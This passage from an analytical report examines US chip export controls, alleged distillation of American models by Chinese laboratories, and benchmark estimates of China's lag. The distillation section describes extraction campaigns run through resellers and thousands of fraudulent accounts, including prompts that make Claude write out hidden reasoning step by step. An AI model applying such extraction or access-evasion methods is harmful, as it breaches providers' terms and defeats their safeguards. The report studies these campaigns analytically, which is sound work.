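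Neither study tests whether the controls made Chinese researchers more interested in efficiency. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for such a response on GitHub, the main website for sharing software. They counted how often developers copied projects related to language models in the weeks around four American policy decisions between August 2022 and December 2024. For activity they attributed to China, the average rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for the United States. They found that China's output of papers on subjects such as model compression and efficient training grew relative to America's after the October 2022 controls.

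The evidence on copying is weak. Jin and colleagues infer a developer's country from the time of day, assigning activity up to hour 17 to China and later activity to the United States. If those hours are in Universal Time, as GitHub's records normally are, the Chinese group includes the European working day and the American morning. One of the four decisions they study was a law that subsidised American chip factories. DeepSeek released V3 in the weeks after the last decision, which gave developers everywhere a reason to look at Chinese software.

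The papers are more relevant evidence, but the study compares their number, not their share of Chinese AI research, which was growing quickly overall. The increase in papers on efficiency could simply reflect that growth. Even a real shift of interest toward efficiency would not show that Chinese models became more efficient than they would have been with unlimited chips.

The three studies make it doubtful that the controls could have stopped efficiency research, and they give little reason to think the controls sped it up overall. More plausibly, scarcity changed what people worked on. For example, hiding communication delays was worth the effort mainly because the H800's connections were slow. But mixture of experts and latent attention save money on any hardware, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to develop both even with plenty of H100s, and it would have had more chips for testing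 alternatives.

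## How distillation passes capability between rivals

A laboratory short of chips can also train its model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), a method called distillation. The teacher's developer has already paid for the computing and the failed experiments, so the laboratory pays only for the teacher's answers and a fairly short training run. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. The dispute is over whether Chinese laboratories distilled American models, against the owners' terms of use, and how much of China's progress came from it.

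### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software then picks one. In the original form of distillation, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, the student learns to match those probabilities. At each position in a text, training reduces the following quantity, which is smallest when teacher and student agree exactly:

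loss = −Σ (teacher's probability of a token × log of student's probability of that token)

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%. From this one position, the student learns both the right answer and that Sydney is the most likely mistake.

An outside customer normally receives only the text, in this case "Canberra", so the sum shrinks to a single term for the word the teacher wrote. Asking the same question repeatedly would slowly reveal the probabilities of the other words, because each answer is sampled from the teacher's probabilities. But measuring Sydney's 8% with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 740 answers, for just one position in one text. Laboratories instead collect answers to many different questions. According to Interconnects, "synthetic data" is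 a better name for this practice.

A teacher model's written answers are most useful when they include the reasoning. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* points out that OpenAI hid o1's intermediate steps from users, whereas R1 displays them. A customer could therefore copy o1's conclusions but not most of the reasoning behind them. Customers can also use a teacher model to write practice problems or to grade the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

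### The small models DeepSeek distilled from R1

DeepSeek tested how much capability a model can gain from another model's written answers. *DeepSeek-R1* describes six student models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek trained them on the 800,000 worked examples it had prepared for R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. For comparison, it put a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without any of R1's answers.

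| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

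The distilled 32B model beat the one trained by reinforcement learning on every test, and by 26 points in mathematics. It was also cheap to make. If the examples average 5,000 tokens and the student goes through them twice, the rule of six operations gives

6 × 32 billion parameters × 8 billion tokens ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

At the speed of DeepSeek's V3 run, training on the examples would take about 1,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $2,500. That is less than a two-thousandth of the compute used for V3. Creating the examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours.

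The sums are small because Alibaba had already paid to pre-train Qwen, and DeepSeek had already paid to train R1. The 1.5B model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the mathematics competition but far below it in science and programming. R1's answers taught the smaller model how to work through mathematics problems but did not give it the knowledge that a large model gets from pre-training.

Distillation is most helpful to laboratories with the least compute. In early trials, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on its own models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, learned to reason well from R1's examples.

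### The evidence against Chinese laboratories

The only direct evidence about V3 and R1 comes from DeepSeek. The company acknowledges that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them. DeepSeek says it did not include these answers on purpose. Almost any model trained on the recent web would have learned from other models in this way.

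The claim that DeepSeek deliberately distilled OpenAI's models appeared within days of R1's rise. David Sacks told Fox News in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence", but he was repeating an allegation he attributed to OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. OpenAI later told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got round the safeguards in its models to develop reasoning faster and more cheaply, according to AMAC, a conservative membership group. OpenAI can see its own usage records, so its claim is stronger evidence than Sacks's, but without those records it remains an allegation. The committee inferred in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025) that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation.

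A much fuller account came from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It described three laboratories that had reached Claude anyway through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Basis for naming the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
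| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | Request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Request data matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure and product timing |

That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns by patterns such as near-identical prompts from hundreds of accounts. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. This method produces worked examples from a model whose own reasoning is hidden.

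Anthropic observed this traffic directly but published only its conclusions, so readers have a detailed first-hand allegation without the records to check it. Records of what the laboratories asked would still not show what they used in training. The case against MiniMax is the most persuasive on that point, because Anthropic was watching before MiniMax released the model it was training, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Anthropic also competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, so it has an interest in how people explain their success.

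DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than 1% of the total, and less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. Anthropic gives no dates for the exchanges and does not connect them to V3 or R1.

American officials then made broader claims. The White House alleged industrial-scale distillation in April 2026, shortly before two House committees opened an inquiry (MeriTalk, *Congress opens inquiry into Chinese AI and data security concerns*). In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without detection (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). Researchers quickly objected that officials had not shown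 their evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

In September the NSA, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The advisory is a set of allegations, though the agencies may have intelligence that they cannot publish.

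The agencies' allegations about DeepSeek do not fit the two models that caused the surprise. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Most did not exist in January 2025. GPT-5 came out in August of that year, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, after the agencies' own period had ended. The agencies may mean the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025. But their list does not include o1, the model that the original R1 matched, and they do not mention mathematics among the skills that DeepSeek allegedly extracted.

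The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. The figure does omit this cost, but the data would not have been expensive to buy. Under the same assumption about length, the 800,000 examples would contain four billion tokens. Even at the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1, they would cost $240,000, or about 4% of DeepSeek's figure. The saving from distillation comes from using research and training that someone else has paid for.

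On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published an inquiry that found "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists their sources as hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. The committees name the September advisory among the documents they reviewed, and their report partly repeats it. Their finding about China's progress is therefore not fully independent evidence, and they inferred it from allegations.

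### The replies

When DeepSeek submitted its R1 paper to Nature, it denied to the referees that the model had learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure, but said that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

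DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI, not other kinds of answers or other companies' models. Nobody outside the company can check it without the training data.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the September advisory by urging the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and crediting China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report for the state-run Global Times that the commerce ministry also called the claims groundless, but added that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry is right about the technique, but that does not answer the more specific charge that the companies used false accounts to get access that the owners had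 refused them.

### How much of China's progress it explains

The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how these Chinese companies develop models. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

The amount of distilled text is a poor guide to how much it improves a model. At 5,000 tokens each, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 65 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the text that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Even so small a share could matter, because the 800,000 examples from R1 came to only about four billion tokens and greatly improved the small Qwen models. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the teacher's answers, as DeepSeek nearly did with Qwen 32B. No such comparison is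 public for Kimi K3 or the other Chinese models at the centre of the dispute.

The evidence on R1 favours the sceptics. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. To rule out exposure to o1's outputs, DeepSeek also tried the method on an Alibaba mathematics model from August 2024, a month before o1 appeared. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. That is far below R1's score, but it shows that a model can learn to reason without copying o1. Fedasiuk likewise attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning.

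V3's training data leaves some doubt about whether American models contributed to R1's success. DeepSeek explains that the data included a great deal of worked reasoning in mathematics and programming texts, which helped V3 produce attempts worth rewarding. If American models generated some of that text, they contributed to R1's success without anyone at DeepSeek deliberately copying from them. Nobody has measured the size of any such contribution.

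Distillation probably matters more to the models of 2026. Several laboratories were building agents, which use software tools over many steps, and good examples of that work are harder to find on the web than solved mathematics problems. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. This is some of the best evidence of dependence on American models, because losing access to them would not delay a laboratory that gained nothing from them. But the claim comes from one unnamed person, and Z.AI was also short of chips at the time.

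*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) plausibly argues that a stronger model's answers give a student model an efficient start in reasoning, especially early in its training, but are not the main driver of Chinese progress, and that Chinese laboratories would not suffer greatly without them. Fedasiuk agrees that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop" China, and points out that Moonshot developed its own method for running swarms of agents. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects the independent laboratories to lose most if distillation stopped, because large technology companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

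These writers know the technical work well, but they are also judging mostly from outside. Their view fits the published experiments better than the agencies' does. Distillation can replace much of the work of collecting examples and some of the reinforcement learning. It does not replace pre-training, and a laboratory still needs skilled engineers to make use of the rival model's answers. It is not known how many months distillation saves.

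### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

All six of R1's students scored below R1 on every test that DeepSeek reported for them, as one would expect from pure imitation, particularly by smaller models. But a laboratory can do more than imitate, and it has several ways to make a student better than its teacher.

The simplest way to improve on the teacher's answers is to discard the wrong ones. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem 40% of the time. If the laboratory asks for eight answers and keeps only those that pass a check, it will have at least one correct solution in 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%, of cases. The student then learns from answers much better than the teacher's average. This works for mathematics and code, where software can check the result, but much less well for essays or political judgements.

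A laboratory can also combine teacher models with different strengths, which the three agencies say the Chinese companies try to do. It can then train the student model further with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step for the models it distilled from R1, but expected it to raise their scores substantially.

If the agencies are right that DeepSeek distilled GPT-4o for R1, then the student model overtook its teacher. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat GPT-4o on 20 of 21 benchmarks. Distillation would not have limited R1 to GPT-4o's level, because reinforcement learning took it well past anything GPT-4o could have taught it.

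Overtaking the laboratory that built the teacher is much harder. By the time a follower has collected the teacher's answers, trained on them and released a model, the leader has usually moved on. MiniMax could switch to the new Claude within a day, but only after Anthropic had released it. A laboratory that relied on distillation alone would stay behind for as long as its source kept improving. To get ahead, it would need a method that the leader lacks. Epoch AI considers this unlikely to happen often, because laboratories with the most compute produced many of the most important inventions, including reasoning models. It is still possible, particularly in a narrow field or if the leader makes a mistake.

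### What a chip count misses

Two laboratories with the same computing power and equally good engineers can produce different models if only one has access to Claude or GPT. To estimate what a follower can build, an analyst therefore has to know which models the leading companies sell access to and how well they keep out resellers. Customs records and satellite images of data centres don't show this. The leading companies hold most of the relevant information, and until 2026 they had published very little of it.

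The value of distillation depends on the student model, so adding a fixed bonus for it would not fix estimates of capability based on computing power. Trained on the same 800,000 examples, Qwen's 1.5B model scored 28.9% on the AIME and its 32B model scored 72.6%. A laboratory with enough chips to pre-train a strong model gets more out of each answer it copies. Anthropic argues that distillation therefore strengthens the case for export controls. The argument is sound for pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning, but weak for the copying itself, which needs few chips.

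The leader can take some of this capability away by blocking access, which it cannot do with chips that a rival already owns. But it cannot take back answers that a rival has collected, and the rival can also learn from other models. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, notes in *How distillation is used today* that open-weight models are now strong enough to train others, which makes it hard to tell where a model's skill came from. Chinese laboratories can learn from one another's models without using American ones. American laboratories also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines used answers from Kimi K2.5, made by Moonshot in Beijing, to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Kimi had learned from Claude, some of Claude's skill would have passed to Inkling.

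An analyst who counts only chips will underrate a follower that has good access to stronger models. The opposite mistake is to attribute the follower's success to copying and assume it will fade once the access ends. That would have been a poor assumption about DeepSeek, because the reinforcement learning behind R1 did not need an American teacher model.

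## Turning a compute gap into a lag in months

At recent rates of progress, a simple calculation converts a tenfold gap in effective compute into a lag of roughly seven to eleven months. The US government's most detailed test of a DeepSeek model, in spring 2026, found a lag of about eight months.

### The formula and its assumptions

Suppose the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and the leader's effective compute grows g-fold a year. The lag is the time since the leader had only as much as the follower has now. In that time the leader's effective compute grew by a factor of R, so if it took t years, then gᵗ = R. Solving for t and converting to months gives

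lag = 12 × ln R ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the largest American and Chinese laboratories, R is about 10 if the published estimates of their chips are right. If methods improve threefold a year and the leader's training compute grows 4.5-fold, g is 3 × 4.5 = 13.5, and

12 × 2.303 ÷ 2.603 ≈ 10.6 months

If the leader's compute stayed constant and only methods improved, g would be 3 and the lag about 25 months. An analyst who accounts for better methods but overlooks how much smaller the leader's training runs were a year ago will therefore get roughly the old two-year figure. With both kinds of growth, a two-year lag would require a ratio of 13.5², or about 180.

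The figure of 25 months is a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes this from the backward-looking gap, which is the lag as usually defined. The backward-looking gap depends on how fast the leader has grown, while the forward-looking gap depends on how fast the follower will grow. If export controls froze a Chinese laboratory's compute while its methods kept improving threefold a year, it would be 11 months behind today but would need 25 months to match today's best American models.

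The formula converts today's compute ratio into today's lag, but the lag stays the same only if the ratio does. If the leader's training compute grew fivefold a year and the follower's fourfold, the ratio would rise by a quarter each year and the lag would grow by about a month.

Using the chip gap for R also assumes that both sides have equally good methods and use the same share of their compute for training. The second assumption is doubtful, since a laboratory can concentrate its chips on one run. If the follower devotes twice as large a share of its chips to its biggest run as the leader does, R falls to 5 and the lag to 7.4 months.

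Even when these assumptions hold on average, the formula can be far off for a particular pair of models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 100 times the compute used for DeepSeek's V3. For that ratio, the formula gives a lag of 21 months. But on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the March 2025 version of V3 scored 136.5 and Grok 3, released a month earlier, scored 138.7. The leading models have gained about 14 points a year on that index since late 2024, so the 2.2-point gap equals about two months of progress.

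### Newer growth rates

The 4.5-fold annual growth rate for training compute is slightly out of date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts it at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The update has no rate for methods, so the table uses both the threefold figure and Epoch AI's tenfold guess from February, which includes post-training.

| Leader's growth per year | Lag if R = 3 | Lag if R = 10 | Lag if R = 30 |
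|---|---|---|---|
| Methods 3×, compute constant (g = 3) | 12 months | 25 months | 37 months |
| Methods 3×, compute 4.5× (g = 13.5) | 5.1 months | 10.6 months | 15.7 months |
| Methods 3×, compute 5× (g = 15) | 4.9 months | 10.2 months | 15.1 months |
| Methods 10×, compute 5× (g = 50) | 3.4 months | 7.1 months | 10.4 months |

Updating the compute figure hardly changes the lag, but the choice between the two rates for methods changes it by three months. Given both published ranges, g could be as low as 8, which would make a tenfold gap a lag of 13 months, or as high as 300, which would make it 5 months.

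The lag depends on the logarithm of R, so it is not very sensitive to the chip count. When g is 15, each tripling of R adds about five months, whether from 3 to 9 or from 10 to 30. An analyst who miscounts a rival's chips by a factor of two gets the lag wrong by three months. The fivefold range in estimates of DeepSeek's fleet shifts the lag by about seven months.

For a given gap in capability, the lag in months is shorter when the leader is improving faster, because the leader passed the follower's present level more recently. The follower is no better off, since its model is still just as far behind in capability. Conversely, a slowdown in the United States would lengthen the lag even if the chip gap stayed the same.

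Such a slowdown is plausible. Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs, and Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. The leading labs would reach that limit around 2027. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate and methods kept improving threefold a year, a tenfold compute gap would amount to a lag of nearly 14 months.

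### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

Giving American and Chinese models the same tests avoids these assumptions about growth. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, has published the most detailed results.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model tested, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

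CAISI's scores, which it reprinted that December, support a milder description than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in open-source software, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%. R1, which is seven months older than V3.1, had solved 25.4%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. A reader could find a large gap or almost none, depending on the test, and CAISI's summary did not convert the scores into months.

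It did so for the next DeepSeek model. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April and published the results on 1 May. The nine benchmarks covered cyber tasks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI ran the model on chips it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. For multi-step tasks, it controlled the software around each model and the amount of text the model could use.

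To combine the results, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students and exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ solves it half the time. CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best reproduced the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. It weighted the five subjects equally, and did the same for the benchmarks within each subject. It then stretched the scale so that a 400-point gain in capability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

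V4 Pro scored 800, with a margin of error of 28 points, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

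If American models gained 460 points in those eight months, they gained nearly 60 a month, so the margin of error equals only about two weeks of progress. But that margin covers only the uncertainty in fitting the scores, not the possibility that another reasonable set of tests would have ranked the models differently.

### Self-reported and held-out results

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as good as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. CAISI scored Opus 4.6 at 999, nearly 200 points above V4 Pro, so the choice of tests changed the gap between the two models by about seven times the stated margin of error.

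Two of CAISI's tests were held-out benchmarks, whose questions have not been published. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. The other was CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and hidden tests check whether the new version works. The results below leave out the cyber test and two mathematics tests on which all three models scored at least 94%.

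| Benchmark | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Held out | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | Held out | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |

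V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 on the public tests but was 16 or 17 points behind it on the held-out ones. V4 Pro may have seen some of the public questions, or very similar ones, in training. But the held-out tests are also harder, and a mathematics test on which every model scores above 90% cannot show which is best. V4 Pro also did poorly on CAISI's cyber test, which is public, so keeping questions secret cannot be the only reason for the gap.

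Other comparisons show the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on private tests, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Z.ai, another Chinese laboratory, placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

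In its technical paper, DeepSeek says that V4 trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That is a longer lag than the two months CAISI inferred from DeepSeek's numbers, and it is much closer to CAISI's own assessment.

### Objections to CAISI's tests

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap between the United States and China widening, while an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, shows it holding steady. The suspicion is fair, because CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls and Lutnick used its previous evaluation to praise American AI.

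CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". It also reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

Committing in advance meant that CAISI could not drop tests on which V4 Pro did well, but it did not make the set representative. Software and cyber tasks made up two fifths of the total, and CAISI had known since September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were weakest in them. The only abstract reasoning test it listed was ARC-AGI-2, so one set of puzzles may have counted for as much as all the mathematics. Outsiders also cannot inspect PortBench, and CAISI had not yet published a full description of it. As with any held-out benchmark, readers have to trust the people who keep the questions secret.

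Such choices may also have affected the later assessment of GLM-5.2. CAISI found that the model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. But CAISI no longer included an abstract reasoning test, the subject in which V4 Pro had done especially badly, so some of the apparent improvement from eight months to six may come from the change of tests. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended.

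Others have mostly measured a lag shorter than eight months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It reports an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026.

Epoch AI and CAISI agree about the size of the capability gap, even though that last figure seems to contradict CAISI. Epoch AI's average gap was 8 points on its index, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI found V4 Pro at the level of GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the best American model it tested. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be seven months of progress. The lag in months can be shorter because progress comes in jumps. When an American laboratory releases a much better model, the gap in points widens that day, but the release doesn't change how long ago American models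 passed the Chinese models' current level.

Estimates of the lag varied even more for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Fedasiuk argued from its results that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index. On Epoch AI's index, a preliminary score put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which scaling01 considers a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general capability. CAISI and its British counterpart tested K3 only on cyber tasks, so they gave no estimate of the general lag.

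Lambert argues more broadly in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that treating the gap as a single distance hides which capabilities the models have. The results for V4 Pro support this, since it was almost level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind it in abstract reasoning. Some summaries give the gap as a difference in performance rather than in time. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, but on a test where most models get nearly full marks, 2.7% could represent a year of work.

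The evidence supports a lag of between four and eight months for the best Chinese models of 2026. CAISI's estimate of eight months is more trustworthy than any figure based on tests that developers chose, because CAISI used held-out questions.

### Working back from eight months

The formula also works in reverse. A measured lag implies a ratio of effective compute:

R = g^(lag ÷ 12)

With g at 13.5 and a lag of eight months, R is 13.5^(8 ÷ 12), or about 5.7. The estimates of chips suggest 10. The answer depends heavily on which measurement of the lag one accepts:

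| Measurement | Lag | Implied ratio (g = 13.5) |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | 2 months | 1.5 |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026, Epoch AI | 4 months | 2.4 |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI | 6 months | 3.7 |
| Chinese models from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI | 7 months | 4.6 |
| V4 Pro, CAISI | 8 months | 5.7 |

V3's lag of seven months behind GPT-4o also implies a ratio of 4.6. SemiAnalysis calculated combined scores of 94.1 for V3 and 95.5 for GPT-4o, close enough for that comparison. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, which would imply a ratio of 7.

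If CAISI is right about V4 Pro, Chinese laboratories had about 1.8 times as much effective compute as their estimated chips would suggest. Several things could account for that, and any one of them would be enough:

- The laboratories have about 80% more compute than analysts have counted, through smuggling or unreported rentals.
- They put a larger share of their chips into their biggest training runs, for example 18% where American laboratories use 10%.
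- Their methods are better than the Americans' by about six months of progress at the threefold rate.
- Training on the answers of American models gave them as much capability as 80% more compute would have.
- American laboratories hold their models back before release about two and a half months longer than Chinese ones do, so the public models understate the real lag.

Some direct evidence supports at least the last of these. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Working out the difference would require comparable dates for Chinese models.

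The explanations can also combine. Three that each contributed a factor of 1.2 would together give a factor of about 1.7, which would explain nearly all of the discrepancy. Or Chinese methods could be worse than American ones, with distillation making up for both the worse methods and the shortage of chips. An analyst cannot distinguish between these possibilities from a single measured lag, because it is one number and there are at least five unknowns. The analyst would also need the training compute of the leading models on both sides and a controlled test of distillation. OpenAI does not publish its training compute, and Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative".

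There may be no discrepancy to explain. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, an eight-month lag implies a ratio of 6.1. If methods improve tenfold, the ratio is 13.6, which would mean that Chinese laboratories get less out of their chips than American ones. The lag fits a ratio of exactly 10 if methods improve 6.3-fold a year, which is very close to the sixfold rate that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated from combined benchmarks. The rate at which methods improve is not known well enough for the short lag to prove that smuggling or copying occurred, or to show that they made no difference.

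## What happened as chips became scarcer

Heim and Huang predicted in early 2025 that the chip controls would start to hurt Chinese laboratories when they had to replace or expand data centres equipped before October 2023. Over the next two years, DeepSeek's largest training run grew less than half as fast as those of the leading laboratories, and by November 2026 the company was rationing its free service. Yet its lag behind the best American models grew much less than one would expect from those shortages.

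### Sixteen months between large models

DeepSeek released V3 seven months after V2. V4, the next model it pre-trained from scratch, came sixteen months after V3, in April 2026.

In the meantime DeepSeek kept upgrading its existing model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an update made by training V3.1 on another 946 billion tokens, about 6% as much text as V3 had learned from. The main change reduced the computation needed to process long texts. V3 compares each new token with every earlier one, whereas V3.2 scores the earlier tokens with a quick, rough method and fully compares the new token with only the top 2,048, or one in 64 in a text of 131,000 tokens. DeepSeek also used more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, compared with about 5% for R1.

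A laboratory short of chips would work this way, but so would one that expected to gain more from reinforcement learning than from a bigger model. The Financial Times offered another explanation in August 2025. Its unnamed sources said DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training while keeping Huawei's for running models.

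V4's published size gives firmer evidence. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token and learned from 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

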